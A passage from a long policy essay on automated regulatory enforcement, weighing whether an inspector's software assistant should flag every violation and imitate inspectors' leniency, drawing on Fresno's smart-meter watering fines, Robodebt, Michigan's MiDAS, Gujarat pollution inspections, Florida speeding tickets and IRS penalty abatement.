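Such a count includes only the violations that the data can reveal. In *El mundo digital y la Inspección de Trabajo*, Díaz Rodríguez (2026) describes how Spain divides the work of checking social security contributions. The social security treasury uses its records to find employers who haven't paid contributions for registered workers. Unregistered workers don't appear in those records, so labour inspectors have to go out and find them. An assistant that flagged every violation in the treasury's records could therefore miss dishonest employers entirely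 while catching all the careless ones.

### Rules written for patchy enforcement

Some legal scholars think it would be bad for the authorities to notice every breach, even if the software made no mistakes. Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008) considered technologies that make an offence impossible or certain to be caught, and argued that lawmakers should use them for some laws but not others. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), by Woodrow Hartzog and three co-authors, developed the objection by pointing out that legislators write many rules on the unstated assumption that officers will be lenient and miss many violations. The size of a rule's penalty and its lack of exceptions may be reasonable only because the rule is rarely enforced.

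In an earlier experiment, the same group asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets from the record of one car's real journey. Programmers told to follow the letter of the law wrote software that issued hundreds of tickets for the drive, while those told to follow its intent wrote software that issued one or two. Hartzog and co-authors concluded that inefficiency protects people, and that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep some inefficiency at another.

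California's watering rules seem to be of this kind. Under state guidance reproduced in the County of Fresno's *Annual Water Conservation Report*, local agencies "retain their discretion in how they use their enforcement resources". West and colleagues found in state reports that most agencies that restricted irrigation during the drought never issued a penalty.

This is a strong objection to automatic penalties. It has less force against telling an official, who can still do nothing, but an official who would never have looked for a trivial breach may feel obliged to respond to one that appears on a screen. But leniency that depends on escaping notice is unfair, because it goes to people whose breaches are hard to see or whose neighbours tolerate them, whether or not they deserve it. If legislators think a rule is too strict to apply in full, they can change it, and they are more likely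 to do so when someone shows them how many people are breaking it.

### The Fresno experiment

Fresno tested complete detection of watering violations citywide. The city had limited summer watering to three nights a week since the mid-1990s, and by 2013 all 114,508 of its single-family homes had smart meters. Between July and September 2018, the city and a team of economists randomly assigned households to twelve groups. Inspectors kept looking for violations in three of the groups, while the meters were used to detect them in the other nine.

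Water meters don't show whether water is used indoors or outdoors, so the city treated very heavy use during banned hours as outdoor watering. The threshold was 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour, depending on the group, and fines also varied by group. On the standard schedule, a household got a warning in its first month with a violation, a $50 fine in the second and a $100 fine in the third. Other households faced half or a quarter of those amounts. Every household received a letter beforehand explaining its assigned method and fines.

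Browne and colleagues analysed 88,904 households. The table compares those under automated detection with the control group, which had inspectors and standard fines.

| Outcome, July to September 2018 | Inspectors | Automated detection |
|---|---|---|
| Households with at least one warning | 2% | 36% |
| Households with at least one fine | 0.1% | 14% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
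| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Water use | baseline | 3% lower |
| Households calling to complain or dispute, per 100 per month | 0.12 | 0.92 |

Punishment became more than a hundred times as common under automated detection, but violations fell by only 17%, and nearly half of the households still broke the rule in any given month. Three months may have been too short for people to reprogramme their sprinklers or replace their lawns, and the effect on water use grew from 1.5% in July to 4% in September.

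Browne and colleagues put the rise in complaints at 1,102%, although the household rates in their own results imply a rise of about 640%. Either way, fewer than one household in a hundred complained in a given month. Automation generated 1,747 extra calls of all kinds over the summer, which led the city to suspend sanctions for twelve days in August while staff caught up. Heavy users and wealthier households were especially likely to call, though households across income levels cut their water use by a similar proportion. The number of notices explains only part of the anger, because among households that received a warning, those under automated detection were about 50% more likely to call than those caught by inspectors. The two groups may have differed in other ways, however.

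Many callers wanted the city to review the notice or the reading, while others explained their water use. The utility logged 176 disputes about filling or draining a pool, and smaller numbers from people who blamed a leak, a hired gardener or water theft. An inspector at the property might have heard these explanations before writing anything down, but the meter recorded only gallons and the time.

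On November 1, 2018, the city council voted to stop fines based on meter data. The Business Journal (2018) quotes one of the sponsors, Garry Bredefeld, as saying residents "question the fairness" of the violations they received. The following April, ABC30's *Fresno's watering rules are changing* (2019) reported that the pilot had generated thousands of complaints and that the city was cutting its fines. The council also lengthened the permitted watering hours and raised the threshold for excessive use to 400 gallons an hour, and automated fines did not return.

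The outcome partly supports both sides. A rule that most of the city was breaking survived for two decades because almost nobody enforced it, as Hartzog and co-authors would expect, and full enforcement became politically intolerable within a few months. But the council then relaxed the rule, so complete detection also showed legislators, as its defenders hope it will, that their rule was out of line with how people lived.

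### Notices without fines

The Fresno experiment tested automatic fines. Every group whose violations were detected by meter also faced possible fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being noticed from the effect of being charged. Two results hint that being noticed mattered. Cutting the fines by three-quarters made little difference to water use or complaints, and consumption dropped soon after the city sent notices, before any fine had reached a bill. But many households had used unusually large amounts of water just before their notice, perhaps because of a leak or a party, and might have cut back anyway.

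Burbank comes a little closer to a test of notices alone, because the utility ran its algorithm only once. West and colleagues compared households just over the cut-off for a violation with almost identical households just under it, and estimate that a notice reduced water use by 31% for the rest of the summer. Weekly use fell by 756 gallons in banned hours and rose by 190 gallons in permitted ones. The estimate is much larger than Fresno's 3% partly because it covers only notified households near the cut-off, whereas Fresno's figure averages over everyone in the automated groups. But the Burbank notices also listed fines of $100 to $500 for further violations, and residents had no way of knowing that the utility would not run the algorithm again.

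The E&E Lab, the University of Chicago group that worked with Fresno, tested information without punishment in a Colorado trial. It sent alerts to residents who watered at inefficient times or too often, and daytime watering fell by 5 to 10%. However, those residents were ignoring advice and had not necessarily broken a rule.

Fresno has continued to send notices based on meter readings. In Burns (2024), *Actions related to updating water conservation measures*, the utilities department asked the council to bring back automated fines, saying that without them the city had "no effective mechanism to enforce compliance". The council postponed the matter in October 2024 and again that December. The department wanted the power to fine and offered no measurements, but it had several years' experience of sending notices without fines.

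In all three places the notice went to the household, whereas an inspector's assistant sends its flags to an official. A flag the official doesn't act on deters nobody, so the deterrence argument for flagging every violation holds only if officials act on a fair share of the flags and firms know that they do. A Wisconsin trial that used satellite images to look for manure spreading is more relevant than those three cases, since people had to decide what to do with its alerts.

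### False debts in Australia and Michigan

Fresno's meters measured water fairly reliably, but in two notorious benefits cases, the software was wrong about whether people owed anything or had broken any rules.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in early 2015. It aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The agency now called Services Australia compared the income people had reported to it with tax office data. When nobody explained a difference, the agency calculated some debts by averaging the tax office's income figure over the period.

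Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and drew benefits in the second half while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would spread the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so the person would appear to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would then be assessed as owing a debt and have to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. This error could affect anyone with irregular work.

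*Accountability and justice*, an advocacy paper, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, an AAP news story, reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Tribunals had repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, but the government kept raising debts based solely on it until November 2019, when the Federal Court found one such debt unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

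The Robodebt findings were false, and a kinder letter would not have corrected them. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface that the *Tasmanian Times* (2023) reprinted. The harsh collection methods were a separate failure. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes private debt collectors with an incentive to mention the enforcement powers available against people who did not pay. The markers meant to identify vulnerable people in their files often lapsed.

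The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies prevent false findings by giving people a clear way to seek review and by publishing the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. To prevent excessive severity, it separately recommended that staff consider a person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, keep recovery proportionate, and generally not pursue a debt while it is in dispute.

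In Michigan, a severe penalty made each false finding more harmful. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, which produced the same kind of error as in Australia. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the claimant did not reply, the software could record them as having committed fraud.

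Fraud means deliberate deception, and silence is very weak evidence of it. Michigan law allowed a fraud penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so a mistaken claim for $1,000 could become a demand for $5,000 plus interest. The agency collected by taking people's wages and tax refunds. In 2017, the agency finished reviewing 40,195 fraud determinations that the software had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those were wrong too. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money, because they had received too much by honest mistake.

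In both systems, the two sets of records did disagree. An assistant that told an official "these income figures do not match, and the cause is unknown" would have been accurate in nearly every case. The errors came in the next step, when software treated the mismatch as a debt or a fraud. Flagging every apparent violation is much safer if the assistant reports only what the evidence establishes, which for many rules is less than a breach.

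### Spain's unused notices

Spain introduced rules for automatic penalties in labour inspection in a royal decree of August 2021, which allows software to issue an infringement notice without the direct involvement of any official. Díaz Rodríguez wrote in 2026 that the administration had still not taken the steps the rules require before the procedure can be used. Spain therefore had no results to show whether such notices are accurate or whether employers accept them.

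One legal difficulty with automated penalties is that Spanish law allows an administrative penalty only where the offender acted deliberately or at least carelessly, a principle called *culpabilidad*, or fault. Software that compares payroll records can show that a contribution is missing, but it is much less able to show whether the employer was careless or had, say, received wrong advice from the treasury. Díaz Rodríguez expects automation to revive old arguments about this principle. Flagging the missing contribution avoids the difficulty because an inspector can then investigate fault.

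### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a good tool can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a regulator oversees 100,000 sites and 2% of them are in violation. Its tool correctly identifies 95% of the sites in violation and 95% of the sites that comply.

There are 2,000 sites in violation, and the tool flags 95% of them, or 1,900. The other 98,000 sites are compliant, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of those, or 4,900. The regulator receives 6,800 flags, of which 1,900 are correct:

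1,900 ÷ (1,900 + 4,900) ≈ 28%

So nearly three out of four flagged sites have done nothing wrong, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise the tool as 95% accurate. The tool also misses 100 sites that are in violation. If the regulator lowers the threshold to catch those, the tool will normally also flag more of the compliant sites, which are far more numerous. In practice, "flag every violation" means flagging every suspected violation, and somebody has to decide how strong the suspicion must be.

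The share of correct flags depends heavily on the error rate for compliant sites. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1% of them, there would be 980 false flags instead of 4,900, and about two-thirds of all flags would be correct. The share also depends on which sites the regulator checks. Among sites where 20% are in violation, perhaps because they have drawn complaints, about 83% of the original 95% tool's flags would be correct.

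A second check helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose an official who is also right 95% of the time reviews all 6,800 flags from the first example and makes mistakes unrelated to the tool's. The official would confirm 1,805 of the true flags and 245 of the false ones, so 88% of the confirmed findings would be correct. At half an hour per flag, the review would take 3,400 hours, or about a year's work for two people. The improvement shrinks if the official tends to agree with the tool.

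Given these numbers, flagging every violation is more attractive for some rules than for others. Software that compares the due date of the plating shop's report with its filing date will rarely be wrong. It is harder to tell from a photograph whether a drum is unlabelled, because the label may be on the other side. A regulator could reasonably ask the tool to flag every late report, but to flag missing labels only when its confidence is fairly high.

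### Keeping a flag apart from a penalty

Fresno shows that a regulator can detect breaches in bulk without fining everyone. Since the council's vote, the city's rules have let meters record incidents and staff send notices, but only violations that staff see for themselves can lead to a fine. However, the code set out in City of Fresno's *Water Conservation Appeal* still counts meter readings as incidents of water waste, and it lets the city cut off a customer who has incidents in more than six consecutive months. Nothing suggests that the city has done this on meter data alone, but the wording would let it cut off a household that has never been fined.

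Other recorded violations can create duties for the regulator. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act directs the Secretary of Labor to cite an employer promptly when an inspection leads the department to believe the employer has broken a rule. It allows a milder notice only for trivial breaches with no direct bearing on safety or health. Given *Heckler v. Chaney*, a court would probably not force the department to cite anyone, but an inspector who has closed a flag about a loose guard rail may still be blamed if someone falls. Inspectors who expect such blame are likely to cite more often, so flagging every violation brings the regulator closer to punishing them all, even though no rule has changed.

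Disclosure is a further risk. The US Freedom of Information Act protects law-enforcement records mainly where releasing them would cause a particular harm, such as interfering with a case. Once an inspector has decided to take no action, there may be no case to protect, so the record of a forgiven breach could be easier to obtain than that of a breach under investigation. Rivals, insurers and journalists might want to see it. American hazardous-waste law also lets private citizens sue firms over continuing violations, even where the regulator has chosen to be lenient. The plating shop would probably be safe from such a suit over its drum, because an employee has already labelled it, but it might be sued over a breach that the inspector had given it a few months to correct.

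Disclosure has benefits too, since the neighbours of a dangerous plant have good reason to know what the inspector forgave. Disclosure is most clearly harmful when the flags are false. If a regulator released all 6,800 flags from the example above as "violations", it would wrongly accuse 4,900 sites. The regulator should therefore not add an unconfirmed flag to a firm's compliance history, use it to raise the firm's next penalty or publish it as a finding.

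Breaches that are confirmed but trivial need different treatment. In Fresno, a household's first incident in a calendar month brings only a courtesy notice, and according to City of Fresno's *Water Conservation Frequently Asked Questions*, a single incident will not affect the household's enforcement history if the household corrects it immediately. A similar rule would let the assistant report the plating shop's drum to the inspector, and let the inspector record that an employee fixed it, without making the shop a repeat offender if another label falls off.

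## Should the assistant copy the leniency inspectors already show?

Fresno published rules setting out its leniency towards first-time offenders, but most inspectors' leniency shows only in how they handle cases. An assistant can copy a written policy if there is one. Otherwise, it has to learn from thousands of past cases to predict what an inspector would do with a new one.

### The case for copying

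An inspector who has visited a plating shop six times may know that its owner is careful and that unlabelled drums appear only when a new employee starts. She may also know that the firm across the road keeps perfect labels but pours its rinse water down the drain. The labelling rule covers none of this, and little of it reaches the file, but it leads her to excuse the first firm and keep going back to the second. A model trained on enough of her choices might learn to do the same, even if she could never have explained them.

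Copying also respects the people who run the regulator, who answer to a legislature for how they use their inspectors. If they have responded to late reports with a warning for twenty years, warnings are in practice their policy. Software that recommended a fine for every late report would change that policy without anyone deciding to.

An assistant that copies inspectors' leniency may even judge better than they do. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared 29 clinicians' diagnoses from a personality test with simple formulas fitted to each clinician's own judgements. The formulas were usually a little more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula treats identical cases identically. A model of a whole inspectorate might similarly average out the effects of tiredness and mood, so that a shop's treatment would depend less on which inspector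 visits.

Copying inspectors' leniency assumes that their choices are mostly good judgement with some noise. Averaging their choices removes the noise, but it keeps any mistake or prejudice that most inspectors share.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The best evidence that officials know something useful comes from Gujarat, a state in western India with strict limits on industrial pollution. Its Pollution Control Board can order a plant to close and have its water and electricity cut off. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the board to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, on the condition that the extra visits were also assigned at random.

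Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' 2014 working paper, which has the same title, describes the trial in more detail. It ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered 960 small and medium-sized plants, many of them textile mills, in industries with high pollution potential. Regional officers normally choose which plants to visit, but for half of the plants the board added new teams that received a random list of plants to visit each morning. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant was in. At the end, independent teams, mostly from university engineering departments, completed a survey that measured pollution at 791 of the 960 plants. Most of the others had closed.

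Plants in the control group received 1.40 inspections a year, and those in the treatment group received 3.24. Citations more than doubled, but costly penalties such as closures did not measurably increase. The share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose only 3.6 percentage points from 61%, which was borderline statistically significant. Average pollution did not clearly fall.

The extra inspections identified few additional extreme polluters. In the first year, inspectors found 35 plants in the treatment group with a reading more than five times the limit, against 33 in the control group, which had less than half as many inspections. The board apparently already knew where the worst polluters were. It largely reserved closure for those plants and gave many lesser violators only a warning or no penalty. This was very lenient, but only about a tenth of the plants met every limit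 tested, so the board could hardly have closed all the others.

The trial changed both the number of inspections and who chose them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how plants and the board behave. In the model, a plant runs its pollution-control equipment if that costs less than the penalties it expects to avoid. The board receives a weak signal of how much each plant pollutes, and distributes a fixed number of inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. After fitting the model to the trial data, they simulated what would happen if the board lost its discretion. In the simulation, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

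That figure assumes the board was trying to reduce pollution. The model's cost of being inspected includes any bribes a plant pays, and an official looking for bribes might well visit the same dirty plants as one trying to reduce pollution. Random visits are also an easy standard to beat. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so a good risk score might choose plants better than either the officials or random selection.

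One result in the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) both supports copying inspectors' leniency and makes it harder. The board never received the final survey's pollution readings, yet control plants with higher readings received more inspections over the following year. A plant at more than five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than a compliant plant of the same type. Accounting for the board's own recent readings barely changed the overall pattern, although the estimates are imprecise.

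So officials seem to have acted on information missing from their pollution records, perhaps complaints or the look of a plant from the road. The case for copying relies on this kind of knowledge. But a model trained on those records would learn only where the officials went. It could learn to send inspectors back to last year's dirty plants, and would be unable to detect when a different plant became the dirty one.

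### Penalties for California's sewage plants

The evidence from Gujarat is mainly about targeting. In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) studied how severely officials punish the violations they know about, which is closer to the question of whether to forgive the plating shop. They used California's records of water-quality violations from 2000 to 2014 and focused on plants that treat household wastewater. Nine regional water boards enforce the rules. Their staff calculate a penalty from many factors, including the harm done, the plant's ability to pay and whether the violation was an accident. Board members can then change the amount.

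Similar violations drew quite different penalties. To find out why, Kang and Silveira modelled each plant as choosing how much effort to put into compliance. The plant knows its compliance costs but the regulator knows only their likely range, so the regulator sets a schedule of penalties for each plant, weighing those costs, the harm from pollution and the trouble of imposing penalties.

Nobody can observe compliance costs directly, so Kang and Silveira inferred them from a change in enforcement. In the mid-2000s California introduced a new computer system for tracking violations and a state office to support the boards, and penalties became more frequent. Plants with lower compliance costs should have responded more. This method works only if those costs stayed the same, and Kang and Silveira found little sign that they had changed. They then inferred the regulator's priorities by working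 out which priorities would make the observed penalties the best choice.

In their model, the researchers replaced the regulator's varying priorities with a single, typical set for every plant. The spread of penalties shrank by only 11%, a change that was not statistically significant. Most of the remaining differences came from compliance costs. Under the model, a regulator should set higher penalties for plants with high compliance costs, because they need a stronger incentive to comply. Many inspectors would probably do the opposite and go easy on a firm that struggles to comply.

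They also simulated two limits on discretion. Under a single penalty schedule for all plants, violations fell by about 6% and total penalties rose by about 1%. But violations rose at large plants and at those that posed a high threat to water quality, and schedules tailored to each plant could achieve the same overall reduction with 2.5% less in penalties. Under the second limit, a fixed charge per violation replaced charges that rise as violations accumulate, and the boards would have had to impose 10% more in penalties to keep compliance at its existing level.

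These modest benefits depend on the generous assumption that each penalty schedule is the regulator's best choice given its priorities, which leaves no room for systematic mistakes. A board that habitually set penalties too low through carelessness would look in the model like one that cared less about pollution or found penalties costly to impose.

The regulators' priorities are also open to question. Regulators acted as if a violation did 47% more harm in counties with high household incomes than in poorer ones. Kang and Silveira suggest that the boards were reflecting what residents wanted, since richer people tend to want a cleaner environment. Residents of a poorer county might disagree, and an assistant trained on these records would learn that pollution there deserves a smaller penalty. Kang and Silveira could not tell legitimate priorities from laziness or corruption. They estimated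 that a regulator who cared intensely about pollution everywhere and faced almost no burden in imposing penalties would cut violations by 51%. That is an upper limit on the share of violations due to officials' private interests, under assumptions they call extreme.

### Nine miles an hour over the limit

Police discretion over speeding tickets did measurable harm in Florida. State law bases the fine on how far the driver exceeded the limit, with a $75 jump at ten miles an hour over. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, examined 1.7 million speeding tickets that the Florida Highway Patrol issued between 2007 and 2016. About a third were for exactly nine miles an hour over the limit, and fewer than one in a hundred were for eight or ten. Drivers don't control their speed that precisely. Officers were stopping people who had driven faster and writing nine on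 the ticket.

About a quarter of officers almost never did this, so Goncalves and Mello could compare drivers ticketed by strict officers with drivers ticketed by lenient ones in the same county and month and on the same kind of shift. Drivers were not assigned to officers strictly at random, but strict and lenient officers wrote similar numbers of tickets, to drivers with similar records, so differences in what the drivers did next probably came from the fine. A harsher fine, averaging about $125 more, reduced the chance of another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points and seems to have slightly reduced the chance of a crash.

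Goncalves and Mello then estimated what would happen if every driver in the sample got the full fine. They relied partly on the officers who never gave discounts, because the later records of those officers' drivers show how people behave when everyone is fined in full. Without discretion, the share of drivers who reoffended within a year would fall by 2.2%, from 35.1% to about 34.3%. In a typical year that would mean about 4,000 fewer offences.

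About half of that effect came from officers' choice of whom to let off. The full fine would have reduced reoffending by 2.3 percentage points among the drivers who got a discount. Among the drivers who got the full fine, it reduced reoffending by only about 0.6 points, and the true effect could be zero. The gap between the two groups is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, but it is consistently in the same direction. Officers gave full fines to the drivers most likely to reoffend, who were also the drivers fines affected least.

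Officials in Gujarat also concentrated on the worst offenders. This worked there because extreme polluters were the most likely to install equipment when the board cited them. The same habit had opposite results in the two places, and an assistant that had learned to copy it would apply it without distinguishing between them.

Goncalves and Mello do not conclude that the Florida officers were wrong. Many people think the worst drivers deserve the biggest fines whether or not the fines change their behaviour, and a state could reasonably adopt that view. But officers probably also give discounts to avoid court, which they are expected to attend when a driver contests a fine. A driver who gets the full fine is about 11 percentage points more likely to contest it. Goncalves and Mello think dislike of court best explains the discounts. If so, an assistant that copied the discounts would be copying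 officers' efforts to avoid an inconvenience it doesn't face.

A more basic problem is that the officers showed leniency by recording false speeds. An assistant with access to the radar reading could recommend a smaller fine for a driver going 18 miles an hour over the limit, but to copy the officers, it would have to report that the driver was going nine over.

### Two inspectors in one kitchen

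Copying an inspectorate's leniency also requires its inspectors to be lenient in similar ways. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Daniel Ho tested inspectors' consistency with the health department that covers Seattle. The department randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to a peer-review programme that lasted about four months. These inspectors visited restaurants in pairs, scored the violations separately, and then discussed their differences. Although both inspectors saw the same kitchen on the same visit, they disagreed 60% of the time.

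The usual excuse for inconsistency is that inspectors see different places. Ho's design rules this out, but it is harder to dismiss in ordinary records. Jonathan Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) separately estimated how likely a plant was to break a rule and how likely an inspector was to detect the breach. The inspectors were highly trained, and the plants were among the most closely regulated sites in the country. Even so, inspectors differed widely in how many violations they reported, and differences between plants did not fully explain the variation.

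A model trained on inspectors like these would roughly average their judgments. That could be better for restaurant owners, because one predictable standard is easier to meet than several competing ones. But an average of people who disagree may not be a standard that any of them would defend. If half of the inspectors always cite a cracked floor tile and half never do, the model estimates a 50% chance of a citation. Depending on where its developers set the threshold, it cites every cracked tile or none. Ho's inspectors instead discussed such cases and used their disagreements to write guidance.

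### Where leniency goes when it is suppressed

If copying leniency is risky, a regulator might prefer to remove it. *When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues from the history of American criminal sentencing that removing leniency tends to fail in two ways.

When a rule takes discretion away from one official, it tends to move to another. In the 1980s and 1990s, legislatures passed mandatory minimum sentences, which many supporters hoped would stop judges from favouring white defendants. But prosecutors still chose the charges, and they were far more likely to bring charges that carried a mandatory minimum against Black defendants. The US Sentencing Commission concluded that mandatory minimums and sentencing guidelines together disadvantaged Black offenders more than the factors judges had weighed before.

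Inspectors and police officers have found similar ways around fixed penalties. Florida's fine schedule gives officers no way to reduce the fine for a given speed, so they record a lower speed. California has a mandatory minimum penalty of $3,000 for serious or repeated water violations, but only 42% of the violations that should have drawn it in 2000–2002 led to a penalty within four years. If an assistant reported every unlabelled drum in an inspector's photographs, an inspector who disliked the results could stop photographing drums.

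The essay also objects that reformers usually make treatment equal by punishing the people who used to be let off rather than by extending leniency to everyone else. Something like this happened in Seattle, where peer review made inspectors more consistent but also increased the violations they recorded by 17% to 19%. Some of the increase was surely welcome, since inspectors were noticing hazards they had previously missed, but restaurants as a group received worse scores.

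This is a reasonable argument for copying existing leniency, since a mirroring assistant at least doesn't make everyone's treatment harsher by default. But the essay argues for another solution. President Obama's clemency programme gave priority to prisoners who would have received a shorter sentence under current law and had served at least ten years. These criteria were broad enough that about 71% of the people granted clemency were Black. President George W. Bush pardoned 189 people, of whom only 13 were not white. Prison sentences are very different from drum labels, and a regulator's leniency often goes to companies. But the example shows that officials can treat people more equally without treating them more harshly, if they are willing to say who the leniency is for.

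### What the files leave out

A regulator that decides to copy its inspectors anyway has to train the assistant on records shaped by the inspectors' own choices. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave one form of this problem its name. A regulator learns whether a site complies only if someone visits, just as a bail court learns whether a defendant will commit another crime only if the judge releases the defendant. Leniency adds a second gap, since an inspector who forgives a breach often doesn't record it.

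An invented example shows how much these gaps can matter. A regulator oversees 1,000 plating shops in each of two districts, North and South, and 200 shops in each district have an unlabelled drum. Inspectors pick shops at random within each district but visit more in the North because the office is there. Northern inspectors write up three-quarters of the unlabelled drums they see, and southern inspectors write up one-quarter.

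| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shops with an unlabelled drum | 200 | 200 |
| Shops visited | 400 | 100 |
| Unlabelled drums seen | 80 | 20 |
| Unlabelled drums written up | 60 | 5 |
| Write-ups as a share of all shops | 6% | 0.5% |
| Write-ups as a share of shops visited | 15% | 5% |

The two districts are identical, but if the developers treat every shop without a recorded violation as compliant, northern shops look twelve times as likely to break the rule. More careful developers would use only the shops that inspectors visited. That removes the error caused by uneven visiting, but northern shops still look three times as likely to break it, because of the drums that southern inspectors saw and forgave.

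The error can grow. Suppose the regulator divides next year's 500 visits between the districts in the ratio of twelve to one, so that the North gets 462 and the South gets 38. If inspectors keep their habits, they will write up about 69 drums in the North and 2 in the South, and northern shops will look about 36 times as bad as southern ones. The new data will seem to confirm the model, even though the drums themselves haven't changed.

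EPA's model for ranking hazardous-waste generators and Albania's inspection software both rely on past records, so either could have this problem. Its severity depends on how inspectors chose which sites to visit and how often they forgave a violation without recording it.

The hardest part is working out why southern inspectors were lenient, and more data of the same kind would not help. Perhaps southern owners label a drum as soon as someone points it out, and the inspectors sensibly move on. Perhaps the inspectors went to school with the owners. Or perhaps, as Lipsky would have suspected, they want to finish work sooner. In all three cases the files contain five write-ups and nothing about the other fifteen drums, so a model can learn that southern shops get leniency but not whether they deserve it. Removing the district from the data may not help, because postcodes, company names and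 types of business can stand in for it. American tax audits came to differ by race in the same way, although the selection software had no data on race.

Researchers face the same difficulty. The Gujarat board documented its inspections, warnings and closures, but usually recorded nothing when it let a matter drop. Duflo and colleagues had to infer that the board had accepted a plant's behaviour when no further action followed within 60 days. They made this inference 7,211 times across 7,423 sequences of dealings between the board and a plant. It is sound for their purpose, because the board did leave the plant alone. But the official may have been satisfied, been merciful or lost the file, and an assistant trained to copy the board's inaction would treat all three as policy.

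Goncalves and Mello could not see drivers whom officers let go with a warning, because their Florida data include only tickets. Even the speeds recorded on the tickets are often false, so a model trained on the tickets alone would overestimate how many people drive exactly nine miles an hour over the limit.

### When past practice is a good guide

Inspectors' past decisions are a better guide to which sites to inspect than to which violations to excuse. Officials in Gujarat found the worst polluters far more efficiently than random selection did, and an assistant that ignored their choices would lose that knowledge. But a regulator that uses those choices to train a targeting model should keep some random visits, because they are the only way to find out about sites that nobody thought to check. In the invented example, inspectors making random visits would soon find that the South has as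 many unlabelled drums as the North.

The decision to copy leniency depends largely on whether the records include the violations that officials forgave. California's water records are unusually good for this because treatment plants have to test their own discharges and report the results. Those reports produced 95% of recorded violations. The violation is on file whether or not anyone acts on it, so a regulator can compare what it punished with what it let go. It can see, for instance, that it has been easier on poorer counties, and decide whether software should continue that.

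It also matters whether inspectors agree with one another, which a regulator can check fairly cheaply by sending two of them to the same site. If they mostly agree, the assistant has a shared practice to learn. If they disagree as often as Seattle's inspectors did, the regulator needs to decide what its practice is before asking the assistant to follow it.

Agreement among inspectors isn't enough, though, because they can all be lenient for the same bad reason. The remaining test is what happened afterwards to the people they let off. Florida's discounts were common and followed a clear pattern, but only the drivers' later records showed that the discounts were going to the people a full fine would have deterred most.

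These tests give different results for the plating shop's two breaches. For the late report, the regulator has the filing date of every report, including the late ones it forgave. It can see how different officials responded to a two-day delay, and whether the firms they excused filed on time the next year. If the responses were consistent and the firms improved, an assistant could sensibly recommend the usual warning. The old files are much less useful for the drum, because they record the drums that inspectors chose to write up and almost nothing about the ones that someone labelled on the spot, which are the cases the assistant would need to learn from.

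## Can leniency be written as a rule and applied automatically?

A regulator that has always answered a two-day delay with a warning could write that practice down and have software apply it. The Internal Revenue Service has gradually done something similar with penalties for late tax returns. It used to decide whom to excuse mainly by judging people's reasons for filing late. In 2001 it added a waiver with fixed criteria, and it gave staff a program for deciding requests. In July 2026 it announced that it would grant the waiver automatically, without requiring a request.

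### Good excuses and clean records

An American who files late usually owes a penalty of 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. Paying late costs another 0.5% a month, according to *First Time Abatement for FTF and FTP Penalties* (2012) on the law blog Federal Tax Procedure. Computers charge most of these penalties without anyone asking why the taxpayer was late. The IRS imposed 37.9 million penalties in fiscal 2012, about three-quarters of them for filing, paying or depositing tax late, according to The Tax Adviser's *Using the First-Time Penalty Abatement Waiver* (2013).

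Congress wrote one kind of penalty relief, for reasonable cause, into the tax code. Taxpayers escape the penalty for filing or paying late if they took ordinary care and still could not meet the deadline. A serious illness or a fire that destroyed their records may qualify. Someone has to judge each taxpayer's explanation, for instance by deciding whether a person who spent a week in hospital in March could still have filed by mid-April.

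Many sympathetic mistakes fail that test. Nina Olson, then the National Taxpayer Advocate (the official who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS), gave an example in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Systemic First Time Abatement Policy Currently Under Consideration by the IRS*. A man posted his return on the due date with a cheque for $200,000, but was ten cents short on the postage. The envelope came back, he posted it again, and the IRS charged him $10,000 for filing late. In 2001 Olson asked Congress for a "one-time-stupid-act" provision to cover such cases. Soon afterwards the IRS created its own version, First Time Abate ("abate" means to remove a penalty).

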